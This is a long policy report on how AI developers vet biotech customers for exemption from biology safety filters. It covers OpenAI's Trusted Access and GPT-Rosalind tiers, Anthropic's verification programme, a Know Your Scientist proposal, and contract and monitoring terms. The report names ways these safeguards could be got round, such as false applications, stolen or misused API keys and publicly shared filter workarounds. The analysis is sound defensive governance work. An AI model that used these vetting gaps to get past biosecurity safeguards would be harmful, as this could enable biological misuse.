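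A request is evidence of bad intent only if an attacker is more likely to send it than an innocent person is. If attackers and vaccine developers are equally likely to ask a certain question, reading it does not change the odds that the sender is one rather than the other. A better classifier can learn to tell a patient's question from a virologist's, which is roughly what Anthropic's did in August, but it cannot tell a malicious virologist from a legitimate one when they ask the same thing.

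Reviewing an account's requests together helps somewhat. Anthropic expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so a filter that misses one request may still catch a later one. An account that repeatedly triggers the filter deserves attention, but a scientist at a gene therapy company would also trigger it repeatedly by asking about viruses. Counting flags therefore identifies people who work on viruses, nearly all of whom are harmless.

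For dual-use questions, then, a better filter is not enough, and the developer needs to know who is asking.

### The first exemptions

Anthropic had reached this conclusion by May 2025, when it released Opus 4 with new classifiers and set up a way for some organisations to get exemptions from them. It offered exemptions only to organisations it already had a relationship with. Anthropic's staff checked by hand that each organisation was legitimate, had basic security measures, and had followed Anthropic's usage policy. Those that passed could be exempted from certain classifiers, but not necessarily all. Anthropic continued to monitor their use and could turn the filters back on if it suspected misuse or if a customer went beyond the agreed purpose.

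The exemptions also helped keep workarounds from attackers, who can use any method that frustrated users find and publish. Anthropic argued in 2025 that few legitimate users would have a reason to look for workarounds, because the filter covered a small number of subjects and anyone it affected could apply for an exemption. This argument was much weaker when Fable 5 launched, because the filter then affected almost everyone who asked about biology and the promised access programme for biologists had not yet opened.

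Exemptions also create a risk that a uniform filter does not. An attacker could win approval under false pretences, or could steal an approved organisation's API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software, and use its exemption. Anthropic considered this unlikely, given its vetting and monitoring and the security it required of exempt customers. It also paid outside firms to watch for leaked keys, especially those belonging to exempt organisations.

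Checking each organisation by hand is workable for a small number of established customers, but it doesn't suit new biotech companies well. A new company may have a good reason to ask about viruses but has no history with Anthropic.

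## Checking who a customer is

A developer that knows nothing about a new customer has to rely on documents and declarations. OpenAI and Anthropic both run application programmes, and OpenAI describes its procedure in some detail. Organisations that want OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer biology restrictions apply for a Trusted Access tier. Those that want GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-science model, apply separately, but the checks are similar.

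### From application to approval

The applicant first describes the organisation and what it wants the model for, and certifies that everything in the form is true. Under the terms attached to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a false statement is a material breach of contract. OpenAI can later compare the customer's requests with the declared purpose and has grounds to end access if the customer lied, but this does not prevent someone with a plausible false story from applying.

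The next check is identity. OpenAI says applicants for GPT-Rosalind go through a government ID check and provide basic business information. This ties the application to a real person whom the police could find later, which should deter attackers who depend on anonymity. It doesn't show what that person intends, since someone planning a first crime can have a valid passport.

Proof of affiliation connects the person to an organisation. If a university employs a virologist, somebody there has looked at her qualifications and probably knows who supervises her. But the university may know nothing about her particular project. OpenAI partly allows for this by warning, in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, that a university email address does not extend an approval to every department or lab.

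The applicant also needs authority to act for the organisation. Otherwise a junior researcher could commit a whole institute to security duties that nobody else had heard of. Any verified member with that authority can apply for GPT-Rosalind, but an owner or administrator of the organisation's OpenAI account must then accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation. In a large company, this usually means that a second person knows about the request, but that person may well work in IT and be unable to judge whether the proposed biology makes sense.

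OpenAI requires the research purpose to fit the institution's mission. A vaccine company that wants help growing viruses passes easily, while an advertising agency making the same request would have to justify it. This requirement catches implausible cover stories. It is much weaker against someone inside the vaccine company, because the help an attacker would want resembles the company's normal work. It can also count against a legitimate company moving into a new field.

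OpenAI also considers how the organisation supervises its staff and protects its accounts, because a good company can still employ a dangerous person or lose a password. The Trusted Access form covers misconduct policies with a reporting channel, basic controls against insider risk (such as periodic reviews of who has access), and a named person who watches for insider threats. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI expects organisations to give access only to people with an approved need and to remove it promptly when the need ends. For its special access programme, it also considers biosafety controls. But the Trusted Access form collects answers as tick boxes, so OpenAI has only the applicant's statement that these measures exist unless it asks for supporting documents, which it may do.

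An organisation may be granted less access than it requested. GPT-Rosalind has two levels of access, and an organisation approved for the lower one needs a further review to reach the higher. A refusal is also hard to interpret, because a company can be turned down without having failed any check. OpenAI describes the GPT-Rosalind preview as a limited release and tells applicants that those it turns down may be eligible later.

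An approved customer may later change owners or lose its safety officer. OpenAI requires Trusted Access customers to report material changes to what they declared, and it can ask for more documents at any time. However, customers with something to hide are the least likely to report a change.

A doctoral student in immunology proposed a firmer system on OpenAI's user forum, in a thread called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. The student wanted OpenAI to verify individual researchers every year through a background check, proof that they work in biology, an automatic search for their publications, and a questionnaire. Yearly checks would identify people who had left the field. OpenAI would also have to judge transcripts and grant documents from every country where it has customers, and the student admitted that background checks are easiest for US citizens.

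### When the seller does the screening

Some customers cannot begin with a public form. OpenAI reserves its special access programme for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, which must request an application from their OpenAI account representative. This is sales vetting, in which a commercial relationship comes before the safety review. The Trusted Access tier is easier to reach because applicants without a signed agreement can accept OpenAI's standard terms. GPT-Rosalind requires an Enterprise or Business agreement, except under a separate plan for academic labs in the United States. Anthropic has a similar mix in cybersecurity. Its *Cyber Use Case* is an open application form but directs organisations with zero data retention to a sales representative.

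A sales representative who has worked with a drug company for two years knows who its scientists are and what they use the software for, and an impostor would find that history hard to fake. But a representative with a sales target also has a reason to help a customer who spends a lot through the review, and little reason to take the time to help a small one. Leniency toward large customers would increase the risk for everyone, while neglect of small ones would mostly hurt legitimate start-ups. This concern is about incentives and does not assume that anyone has behaved badly.

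OpenAI says it takes a conservative approach that puts safety first in dual-use cases. For GPT-Rosalind, it promises that a member of its team will review each submission, but it does not say whether that person works in safety or sales. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program and enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. The government has no sales target, but it has preferences of its own, and the first customers were all American. Both companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, since a biological attack that used their model would cost them far more than any contract is worth. That reason may carry less weight when a large customer wants an answer this week, because such an attack is a remote possibility.

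Anthropic has another conflict of interest because it also works in biology. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that the company's biology work had moved beyond computer evaluations. A drug company that applies for access may therefore have to describe its plans to a potential competitor. Even if Anthropic's reviewers never pass anything on, a careful applicant with an unpatented idea will describe its purpose as vaguely as it can. A vague purpose is harder to check against the institution's mission or later requests. Review by an outside body would reduce this problem.

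### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google and Microsoft have both used tiered access for specialised biology tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind controls access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a version hosted on Google's computers, but only users who demonstrate an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. This rule is odd as a safety check because it
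excludes a well-run drug company but admits a malicious academic, presumably because it protects Google's commercial interests as well as the public.

In a study published in *Science*, Microsoft researchers tested whether AI-designed sequences could get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Some of the resulting data and tools could have helped people evade that screening, so Microsoft worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) to arrange tiered access to this material. IBBIS has no model to sell, so its involvement avoids some of the conflicts of interest that arise when a seller vets its own customers.

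Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and to the end users of products built on Claude, but it does not identify them to Anthropic. OpenAI avoids part of this problem with GPT-Rosalind by not offering the model on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers. A biotech company that buys all its computing from Amazon therefore needs an additional contract, directly with OpenAI, to use the model.

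### The Know Your Scientist proposal

Researchers discussed customer checks for biology before OpenAI or Anthropic introduced any. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) listed "know your customer" among seven promising measures against the misuse of biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on biological data such as protein sequences. In *Know Your Scientist* (2026), Feldman, Feldman and Anton objected that such proposals had remained single-sentence recommendations, and worked out a three-tier scheme.

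They argue that filters work badly in biology. A search for similarity to known pathogens misses designs that resemble nothing in the database, and no current method can reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein will be harmful. They think checking whether the developer can trust the user is more realistic.

In Tier I, researchers apply through their own institution, which confirms who they are, assesses the proposed use and vouches for them. The developer keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this. For riskier tools, it can ask for more, such as a biosafety committee or a good compliance record. Universities, hospitals, government laboratories and company research departments could take part. Institutions could also sponsor outsiders, including independent researchers, and would then be responsible for their conduct. People barred outright would include anyone on US sanctions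 or terrorism lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

Tier II screens what the model produces. Suppose a researcher generates sequences that resemble influenza proteins. If she had declared that she was developing an influenza vaccine, a reviewer would confirm this and let her continue, but if she had declared that she was analysing mitochondrial genomes, the mismatch would lead to a closer review. Tier III looks for such mismatches over a longer period, and a person has to review the case before the developer suspends anyone. Both tiers depend on the quality of Tier I, because a false but well-chosen purpose makes suspicious work look normal.

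The main penalty is loss of access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users could lose it for all its staff. Feldman and colleagues also want developers to share a list of users they have excluded. Without one, a developer might hesitate to drop a customer who could move to a competitor.

The proposal makes good use of what employers know, since a laboratory head who has seen a researcher work can judge them better than a reviewer at an AI company who has only seen a form. But institutions want access to good models, so a university that vouches for its own staff has a conflict of interest much like a salesperson's. The threat of cutting off the whole institution is meant to correct this. A developer may be reluctant to carry out that threat, though, if it means losing a large customer and denying access to thousands of innocent scientists because of one person.

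Cost is another objection. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argued that managed access would be prohibitively expensive for the academic groups that develop most of these tools, and was probably not the right measure for current tools. The cost is a serious problem for a university laboratory that publishes a protein model, but much less of one for OpenAI or Anthropic, which already pay people to review applications.

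The scheme also suits specialised tools better than general ones. Feldman and colleagues argue that people outside research have little reason to use software that could design a dangerous pathogen, whereas a large part of the population uses popular language models for legitimate purposes. The provider of a general model such as Claude could not require a sponsor for every schoolchild who asks about viruses, so institutional vouching is practical for these models only for the exemption from the filter.

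### How far the comparison with banking holds

Feldman and colleagues modelled their scheme on the rules against money laundering, which require banks to verify customers' identities, refuse service to people on official lists, and watch for suspicious patterns of transactions. A bank usually cannot tell from a single transfer whether the money is clean, just as an AI company cannot tell from a single question whether the person asking is dangerous. In both cases, identity checks and monitoring work better together. A bank that knows its customers but does not monitor them misses gradual misuse, and if it monitors anonymous accounts, it cannot trace what it finds to anyone.

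Banks are legally required to check who their customers are, and regulators inspect them and can fine them. The Know Your Scientist scheme, by contrast, needs no new law, so companies could adopt it immediately, but they could also relax it as soon as a competitor attracted customers by asking for less information.

Banks also have better shared information. AI companies can use the same sanctions lists, but a biologist with no record will not be on them. A specific legal provision lets US banks exchange information about suspected money laundering. A shared registry of excluded scientists would need rules about who can add a name and how to remove someone listed by mistake. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to the companies that adopt the scheme.

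AI companies would find banks' experience even harder to copy. Banks handle enormous numbers of transactions, and investigators uncover enough laundering to show what it looks like. Attempts to build biological weapons are so rare that an AI company has few real cases to learn from. Mistakes could also do more harm. Financial rules accept that some laundered money will get through because society can tolerate the damage, but a single missed customer who succeeded in starting a pandemic would be a catastrophe. Courts can sometimes recover stolen money, but a company cannot take back an answer.

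Banks check their own customers, whereas Know Your Scientist leaves most of that work to the customer's employer. A closer precedent is the Federal Select Agent Program, which governs American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register and name a responsible official, and individuals must also pass a federal security assessment. Most AI access programmes concentrate on the institution rather than the individual.

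### Vetting an organisation or vetting each user

Vetting organisations takes far less work than vetting each user. If a drug company with 2,000 researchers applies for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI might verify only the applicant and the administrator who authorises activation, and the company chooses who else gets the model. OpenAI recommends that enterprise customers keep it switched off by default and turn it on for a selected group. The company is also better placed than OpenAI to know if an employee has just resigned in anger.

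Approving an organisation does not confirm who is using its account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reported that some attempted misuse of AI models involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of enterprise customers, which are difficult to detect without monitoring. The report covered misuse in general, but credentials that carry a biology exemption could be stolen in the same way.

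Checking each user makes a stolen password less useful, if users must prove their identity again when they log in. It also helps scientists whose employers have no contract with the developer. But an individual applicant may have no biosafety committee and no colleague who would notice something strange. Individual vetting also doesn't stop qualified people with bad intentions. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* suggests that this danger is more than theoretical.

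A compromise is to verify the head of a laboratory, who then adds the other members. Someone who runs a group of ten knows its members much better than an administrator knows 2,000 employees. Anthropic uses this method for the free and discounted subscriptions described in *Expanding support for scientists*, and OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind also works through the laboratory head. But Anthropic's plan does not lift the biology restrictions.

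Carter and Butchello make the amount of checking depend on how dangerous a tool is and how the user gets it. Their framework covers biological design tools and has four levels of risk:

| Risk of the tool | Use through an API | Download of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Anyone | Email or phone check, and a relevant affiliation |
| Medium | Email or phone check, and a relevant affiliation | Also a stronger identity check, a link to the scientific community and a reason for access |
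| High | Also a stronger identity check, a link to the scientific community and a reason for access | Also documents for a specific project |

API users face lighter checks because the developer can monitor what they do and cut them off. The stronger identity check could be a video call or a government ID, and the reviewer could look for publications or conference talks. Most of these checks concern the individual, and none requires the employer to have an insider-threat officer. OpenAI does require one, which is more than Carter and Butchello would ask even for the riskiest tools. That may be reasonable for a general model, since it can also explain laboratory work that a design tool leaves to the user.

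### Applicants who do not fit the form

Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of the experts they interviewed wanted a person to make the decision, because automatic checks handle unusual cases badly. Several kinds of legitimate applicant are hard to check automatically.

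A start-up with two founders can prove its identity easily. Checking the founders' affiliation adds little, because they created the organisation, and either of them has authority to apply. The governance checks suit such a company even less. OpenAI's examples of insider-risk controls include separation of duties between people with privileged access, and its examples of reporting channels include anonymous ones. A two-person company has nobody else to take on the duties, and a report from one founder can't be anonymous to the other. The form could therefore encourage the founders to exaggerate their controls by ticking the boxes anyway.

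A reviewer would learn more from the founders' publications, a call to an investor, or the safety officer of the building where they rent laboratory space. An address alone proves little. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* describes a test in which a fragment of the Ebola genome was shipped to a coworking office without any questions. Under the Know Your Scientist scheme, a university could sponsor the founders, but it would take responsibility for a company it does not control.

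A contract laboratory may have an excellent biosafety record, trained staff and a long list of customers, and pass every check on its own organisation. But it does research for clients who often want to remain anonymous, and the AI company never meets these clients, even though their purpose is the one that matters. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind to internal work by authorised personnel and forbids customers from giving outsiders access through a product or service. These terms bar a client from using the model directly, but it is less clear whether they allow a laboratory employee to use it on a client's project and send the client a report.

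Anthropic's usage policy applies to people who submit inputs to Claude and to the end users of products that include it, so it arguably does not cover a contract laboratory's client who only reads a report. Banks face a similar problem with shell companies, and US rules require them to find out who owns or controls many of their corporate customers. An AI company could require contract laboratories to find out who owns or controls clients that want restricted work, keep the names on file, and disclose them only if an investigation requires it.

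Community laboratories, where members of the public pay to use shared equipment, are harder to classify. They may have a good safety officer and regular training, but their members are not employees and can join or leave within weeks. A developer that approves the whole laboratory gives access to people nobody has vetted, while one that refuses shuts out careful amateurs because of how the laboratory is organised. Carter and Butchello would accept membership of a relevant group as evidence of affiliation, which would at least let these users apply for lower-risk tools. For riskier tools, the laboratory could nominate individual members with specific projects, and the developer could check each member.

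Cost can keep researchers at universities outside the United States from getting access. In the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan complained that OpenAI's filter blocked questions about viruses. The virologist's university had no budget for an institutional account through which to seek Trusted Access, so researchers there paid for their own subscriptions. Another academic in the thread worried about scientists in Brazil and other countries, who already have less access to equipment and software. In another thread on the same forum, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, the user csernab had the impression that Trusted Access was available only in the United States, or at least hard to get as an individual.

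OpenAI no longer limits GPT-Rosalind to the United States, but its academic plan is only for laboratories at US universities. Laboratories elsewhere need an Enterprise or Business agreement, so a researcher with a real university post and a legitimate project can fail to qualify because the university has bought neither. The virologist in Taiwan suggested that OpenAI could check a researcher's university web page, staff ID and email address instead. Anthropic already verifies laboratory heads around the world for its discounted subscriptions, so checking foreign academics is evidently possible. Access to restricted biology help would require a more thorough check, but that check need not depend on whether the university has a sales contract.

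## Deciding what an approved customer may do

OpenAI and Anthropic approve a customer that passes their checks only for certain models, certain products and a declared kind of work. Approval for one does not automatically carry over to another, so a drug company can have an approved account and still be unable to use the model it wanted.

### The programmes on offer at the end of 2026

OpenAI's Trusted Access tier covers its mainline models, the general-purpose ones it also sells to everyone else. OpenAI is willing to approve uses such as vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health, regulatory work and supervised teaching. Investors may qualify too, because the list includes "life-sciences diligence", such as examining a biotech company before funding or buying it. But a customer may do only what its approved application describes, so a diagnostics company cannot use the models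 to develop vaccines unless its application included that work.

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised family of models, comes in two tiers. The lower tier, Discovery, is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, writing scientific code, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The higher tier, Research, is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work. It includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of Research customers can use so far. Research customers have the stronger models but have also been through an additional review, and OpenAI monitors them less strictly than Discovery customers.

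Laboratories at US universities can get GPT-Rosalind through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which includes free seats but no API access, so they can question the model in ChatGPT but cannot build it into their own analysis software. Anthropic offers academics more seats, but with narrower permissions. *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 one-year subscriptions for scientists around the world, with standard seats free and seats with higher limits at $15 a month. These seats come with the ordinary biology filter, so an academic virologist would still have to apply for an exemption.

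OpenAI also has a separate programme, Rosalind Biodefense, for governments and developers of defences against biological threats.

Anthropic's exemption is the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which vetted customers get Claude Mythos. It reportedly offers a standard grant, which covers a whole team and comes up for renewal every year, and a high-risk grant, which covers a single project and comes up for renewal every six months. Anthropic did not include these terms in its Mythos 5.1 announcement or on its Mythos 5.2 product page, so applicants should confirm them before planning around them.

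The programme has grown since September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) calls it "recently expanded" and invites organisations with beneficial biomedical uses to apply. Anthropic was also arranging with the US government to admit foreign organisations.

| Programme | Who may apply | Models | What it opens | What stays closed | Length of approval | Where it works |
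|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose biology research fits their mission | Mainline models | Biology work described in the approved application | Uses outside the application | No fixed term, but OpenAI can end it | OpenAI's services, under the customer's agreement |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Rosalind 5.5 | Everyday research | Research-tier models, products for outsiders | No term in OpenAI's guide | ChatGPT and Codex, and the API with separate approval |
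| GPT-Rosalind Research | The same organisations, after further review | Rosalind 5.5 Research, and GPT-6 Rosalind Research for some | Frontier biological work | Products for outsiders | No term in OpenAI's guide | As for Discovery, but the GPT-6 model is not in ordinary chat |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities, through the laboratory head | GPT-Rosalind | Research by the laboratory's members | API access, products for outsiders | Set by the plan's own terms | A ChatGPT Business workspace |
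| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals and organisations | Claude Mythos, now version 5.2 | Professional biology research and development | Other restricted subjects, such as cybersecurity | Reportedly a year for a team, six months for a high-risk project | No platforms named on the product page |

The column on what stays closed is the hardest to fill in, and applicants also have trouble finding this information. OpenAI's guide to GPT-Rosalind explains at length what the models are good at but doesn't list the biological topics that each tier's safeguards still block. Publishing a detailed list could help attackers by showing them where the filter starts. Without one, a company may spend weeks on an application and discover only afterwards that its main project is still off limits. OpenAI could avoid much of this problem by letting applicants submit a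 few sample questions and telling them which ones the tier would allow.

### A specialist model or the same model with a different filter

The choice between OpenAI's separate biology model and Anthropic's single model with two sets of safeguards affects both how useful and how safe the access is.

A specialist model can do some jobs better than a general one. OpenAI designed GPT-Rosalind to work with scientific tools and databases over many steps, and recommends it mainly to computational biologists and others in early drug discovery. For example, a scientist can give the model a large file of genetic data and ask a question, and the model chooses and runs an analysis. A company whose main problems are in manufacturing or clinical trials would probably gain less from it.

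The drawback is that specialist models take time to catch up with general ones. Discovery customers get Rosalind 5.5, although OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra as a general model. A customer in the Trusted Access tier, which covers mainline models, may therefore be using a newer model than a Discovery customer with the specialist biology model. The delay has some safety value, because an older model gives a dishonest customer less to misuse, but it disadvantages everyone else.

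Anthropic's customers do not have this delay, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 together with Fable 5.2. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A company that has built its software around Fable can also expect it to behave much the same with Mythos, since the underlying model is identical, but would have to retest everything with GPT-Rosalind.

Anthropic's two versions perform almost equally well on many scientific tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. It attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. A chemist or bioinformatician who rarely triggers the filter might reasonably decide that a gain of 0.7 percentage points does not justify applying for access to Mythos.

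That average is of little use to a virologist, however. The filter covers nearly all of virology but leaves much of science alone, so the loss falls on a few people. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, it also let Opus 5 finish the biology tasks that the filter had diverted, which kept the score up. A scientist whose question Opus 5 also refuses gets no answer.

Changing the filter also does not change the model's training, so an approved customer whose request passes the filter may still get a cautious or incomplete answer. A developer that trains a separate model can train it to treat its users as vetted scientists. Anthropic would presumably have to rely on instructions to the model, which are less effective than training.

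Neither design is clearly more secure. A separate model limits the damage if the public model's filter fails, but OpenAI's general model did slightly better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology questions. The public model therefore needs a strong filter even with a specialist model sold alongside it.

### Approving teams, projects and products

A developer also has to decide how much work one approval should cover. Approving a whole team suits the way scientists work, because a biologist may switch from one protein to another within a week. New employees can join without a fresh application, and nobody has to decide which project a general question belongs to. But a very broad approved purpose, such as "vaccine research", makes almost any question about viruses look normal.

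If the approval covers one project, a reviewer can compare the customer's requests with a specific plan. A customer approved for an influenza vaccine project, for example, would have to explain a long series of questions about an unrelated virus. The permission also ends when the project does, so fewer forgotten accounts stay open.

Renewing approval for each project separately adds paperwork. A company with three high-risk projects, each renewed every six months, would go through six renewals a year, compared with one for a team whose access is granted a year at a time. A project that ran for five years would need nine renewals after the first approval. If a reviewer is slow with any of them, scientists could lose access to the model in the middle of an experiment. Large companies have staff who handle compliance, while in a start-up it usually falls to a founder.

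Frequent renewal addresses a problem with OpenAI's programmes. A project can become riskier as it develops, for instance if a team begins with a harmless virus and later wants to repeat its work with a pathogen. OpenAI's Trusted Access terms have no renewal date, so the company has to rely on the customer reporting such a change, on its own monitoring, or on deciding to ask for new documents. With a six-month grant, someone has to ask about changes at least twice a year. Whether this helps depends on the reviewer, since a renewal that only requires ticking "no changes" adds very little protection.

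The terms reported for Anthropic combine the two approaches, with team approval for most work and project approval for the most dangerous work. This seems sensible because it focuses most of the reviewing effort on a few cases, but it also gives customers a reason to describe their work as standard. How well it works therefore depends on how Anthropic separates standard from high-risk work, and on whether it checks the applicant's own classification.

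OpenAI also limits each approval to a specific model and product. A customer approved to use GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT needs separate approval for the API. A customer with API access to an older Rosalind model does not automatically get the GPT-6 version. The API deserves its own review because a program can send thousands of requests without anyone reading the answers, and because a customer could give others access to the model through its own software.

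The customer's own administrators then decide which employees get the model. In large organisations, they give approved users a special role, as OpenAI recommends. GPT-6 Rosalind Research starts with a two-week preview during which it is off unless an administrator turns it on. These settings are easy to get wrong because an employee can have several roles, and a role with access turned on overrides one with access turned off. If an administrator removes a departing project member from one group, that person may still have access through another.

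### Whether anyone should get past the weapons block

Drug companies need help with viruses and toxins, but hardly any need help with weapons work. The simplest rule is therefore to relax the filter on dual-use research for approved customers and block weapons work for every customer. OpenAI follows this rule in its special access programme, which blocks content associated with weaponisation even for approved institutions.

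Anthropic's practice has been more flexible. When it first exempted some organisations in 2025, its only biology classifiers were aimed at weapons, so an exemption meant relaxing part of the weapons filter. A year later, The Decoder reported that Anthropic planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed and only the cybersecurity ones left in place. The programme that opened in September is more cautious. Anthropic says it gives professionals a set of safeguards designed for research and development, "while all other safeguards remain in place". It is unclear from this wording whether the remaining safeguards include the older weapons classifiers.

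The best argument for a hard block is that it still works when vetting fails, such as when an employee turns against the company or someone steals a password. It also does little harm to legitimate companies if it is narrow.

Keeping a block narrow is difficult, as Anthropic's experience with its filters shows. If no customer can get an exemption, a legitimate scientist whose question is blocked has nobody to appeal to. A developer could reduce this problem by having a person review disputed blocks for approved customers, who are few enough to make this practical.

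Defensive work is harder to accommodate. People who build detectors, plan vaccine stockpiles or screen DNA orders have to think about what an attacker might do. For example, when Microsoft's researchers tested whether AI-designed sequences could get past DNA screening, they had to produce the kind of sequence that screening is meant to stop. A hard block could prevent such a study. But exempting a few organisations makes them attractive targets, because their credentials would give access to material that other customers can't get.

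A separate programme for defensive work is a reasonable answer. It would have few customers, many of them already work under government security rules, and a developer could supervise each one closely. Ordinary biotech companies would remain subject to the hard block and would have little reason to object.

### A gene therapy start-up applies to both companies

Suppose a company with 15 employees in Massachusetts is developing a gene therapy for an inherited heart disease. The therapy carries the gene in an adeno-associated virus stripped of its own genes. This type of virus does not cause disease in people. The company wants to use an AI model to keep up with published research, analyse sequencing data, redesign the virus's shell so that more of the virus reaches heart muscle, and work out why some production batches contain too little virus.

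Without approval, the company can do roughly the first two jobs. OpenAI's Rosalind Workbench, a set of research tools, includes standard checks and analyses of sequencing data and does not require access to GPT-Rosalind. Fable 5.2 can help with general programming and statistics. The other two jobs are a problem because they involve virology, which Anthropic still restricted after its August changes, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Requests about shell design or low yields would probably go to Opus 5, which may or may not answer.

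#### What OpenAI could offer

At OpenAI, a company founded to develop gene therapies would naturally start with the Trusted Access tier. It doesn't need a negotiated contract, and therapy development is one of OpenAI's approved uses. The company has to pass identity checks and show that the research fits its own mission, which is easy for a gene therapy business.

The governance questions take more work to answer. With 15 employees, the company could have its head of operations watch for insider threats and a board member take staff reports of misconduct. It should also write down how often it reviews who has access, because OpenAI may ask for evidence later.

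The description of the research deserves the most care. If the founders write only "computational design of viral shells", their questions about production batches will fall outside the approved use. A reviewer will learn almost nothing from "gene therapy research". The founders would do better to name the virus and the disease, list design, laboratory testing and production separately, and state which work the company does itself and which it pays others to do.

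If the mainline models are not good enough at shell design, the next step is GPT-Rosalind. The company would need a Business or Enterprise agreement, and OpenAI would decide which tier it qualifies for. The Discovery tier would cover literature research, data analysis and experiment planning. Redesigning the virus seems to fall under the Research tier, which involves a further review. Even then, the company might get only Rosalind 5.5 Research, because OpenAI has opened the GPT-6 version only to a limited set of organisations.

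If a start-up's founder is also a professor whose university laboratory has the Rosalind Academic Plan, the start-up still cannot use the laboratory's seats. The approval covers the laboratory's own work by its authorised members, and the start-up is a different organisation.

#### What Anthropic could offer

The company would apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos 5.2. If the reported terms are right, the standard grant for a team fits best, because all four jobs belong to one therapy and the virus is a common laboratory tool. The company would renew it once a year. It should be ready to show at least what Anthropic checked for its first exemptions in 2025.

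The outcome would be simpler than at OpenAI, because the company would have one model for all four jobs, the same one its programmers may already know as Fable. The model would still have the ordinary cybersecurity restrictions, because Anthropic runs a separate programme for those. These restrictions matter little to most gene therapy companies, although an engineer who tests the security of the company's own servers might run into them.

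A second therapy could require the start-up to go back to both developers. Some gene therapies use lentiviral vectors, which scientists make from HIV by removing the genes that let it multiply. These vectors have a long record in medicine, but a reviewer may well examine them more closely than the start-up's first virus. If the start-up adopted them, it would have to tell OpenAI, because its application would no longer be complete. At Anthropic, it might need a separate high-risk grant for that project, while the rest of the team continued under the standard one.

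#### What remains closed

OpenAI's approval would not let the start-up build GPT-Rosalind into a product for other companies. If the start-up became good at redesigning viral shells, for example, it could not sell that as an online service that partly relied on GPT-Rosalind, because customers OpenAI had never checked would then be using the model.

The same rule affects the production problem. Small gene therapy companies often pay a contract manufacturer to make their virus, so the first people to see a bad batch are the manufacturer's employees, who cannot log in under the start-up's approval. The manufacturer would have to apply for its own approval, or one of the start-up's scientists would have to collect the details and ask the model. The second option is slower, and some of the small observations that matter most in troubleshooting could get lost.

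## Contract terms, monitoring and withdrawal of access

A company that applies for OpenAI's Trusted Access tier accepts the contract terms in the application form, before OpenAI decides whether to approve the application. The terms are a short addendum to the customer's ordinary agreement, and most of the seven clauses impose a duty or a financial risk on the customer. After approval, OpenAI monitors how the customer uses the models. Monitoring works best when the seller keeps the customer's questions and the model's answers, but many biotech companies would prefer that these not be kept at all.

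### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

In the second clause, the customer guarantees to OpenAI that its application is true "in all respects". A company can break a guarantee through an innocent mistake, so this is stricter than a promise to be honest. The customer must report material changes, but failing to report any outdated information also counts as a material breach, so it is safer to report small changes too. Such a breach also counts as a breach of the ordinary agreement, which could put the company's other OpenAI services at risk.

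This clause makes the customer responsible for keeping the application up to date. A small company needs to keep a copy and have someone reread it whenever a project, owner or key employee changes.

Clause 3 limits the customer to its approved uses and requires that the institution has authorised the research. The customer has to judge whether a new experiment fits those uses, and it bears the consequences if OpenAI disagrees. At a university, a committee or department head usually authorises research. A start-up may have no such procedure, so its founders should record who approves each project and when. A scientist who uses the account to help a friend at another company would break this clause even if the friend's work were harmless.

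Clause 4 contains the governance promises, which the customer must keep while it is in the programme. The person the customer names to watch for insider threats must also "proactively" monitor and oversee access. If a 15-person company gives this job to its head of operations, that person has to check regularly who is using the models and for what. It makes sense for the customer to do this monitoring, because OpenAI can see the customer's traffic but not a stolen laptop or a bitter dispute in the laboratory.

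The same clause gives the customer 24 hours to report any suspected or actual unauthorised access, any misuse, and any violation of the terms. The addendum doesn't make clear whether the 24 hours begin when the event happens or when the company discovers it. The limit also applies at weekends, so a small company needs a second person who can send the report when the first is away. By comparison, OpenAI (2026) asks US government customers in its agreement for them to report unauthorised access "promptly".

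A short deadline is reasonable, because a thief could get a lot of help from a model in a week. But a company that reports a suspicion risks losing its access, which gives it a reason to investigate quietly first. OpenAI could reduce this problem by promising not to penalise customers for prompt reports that turn out to be false alarms.

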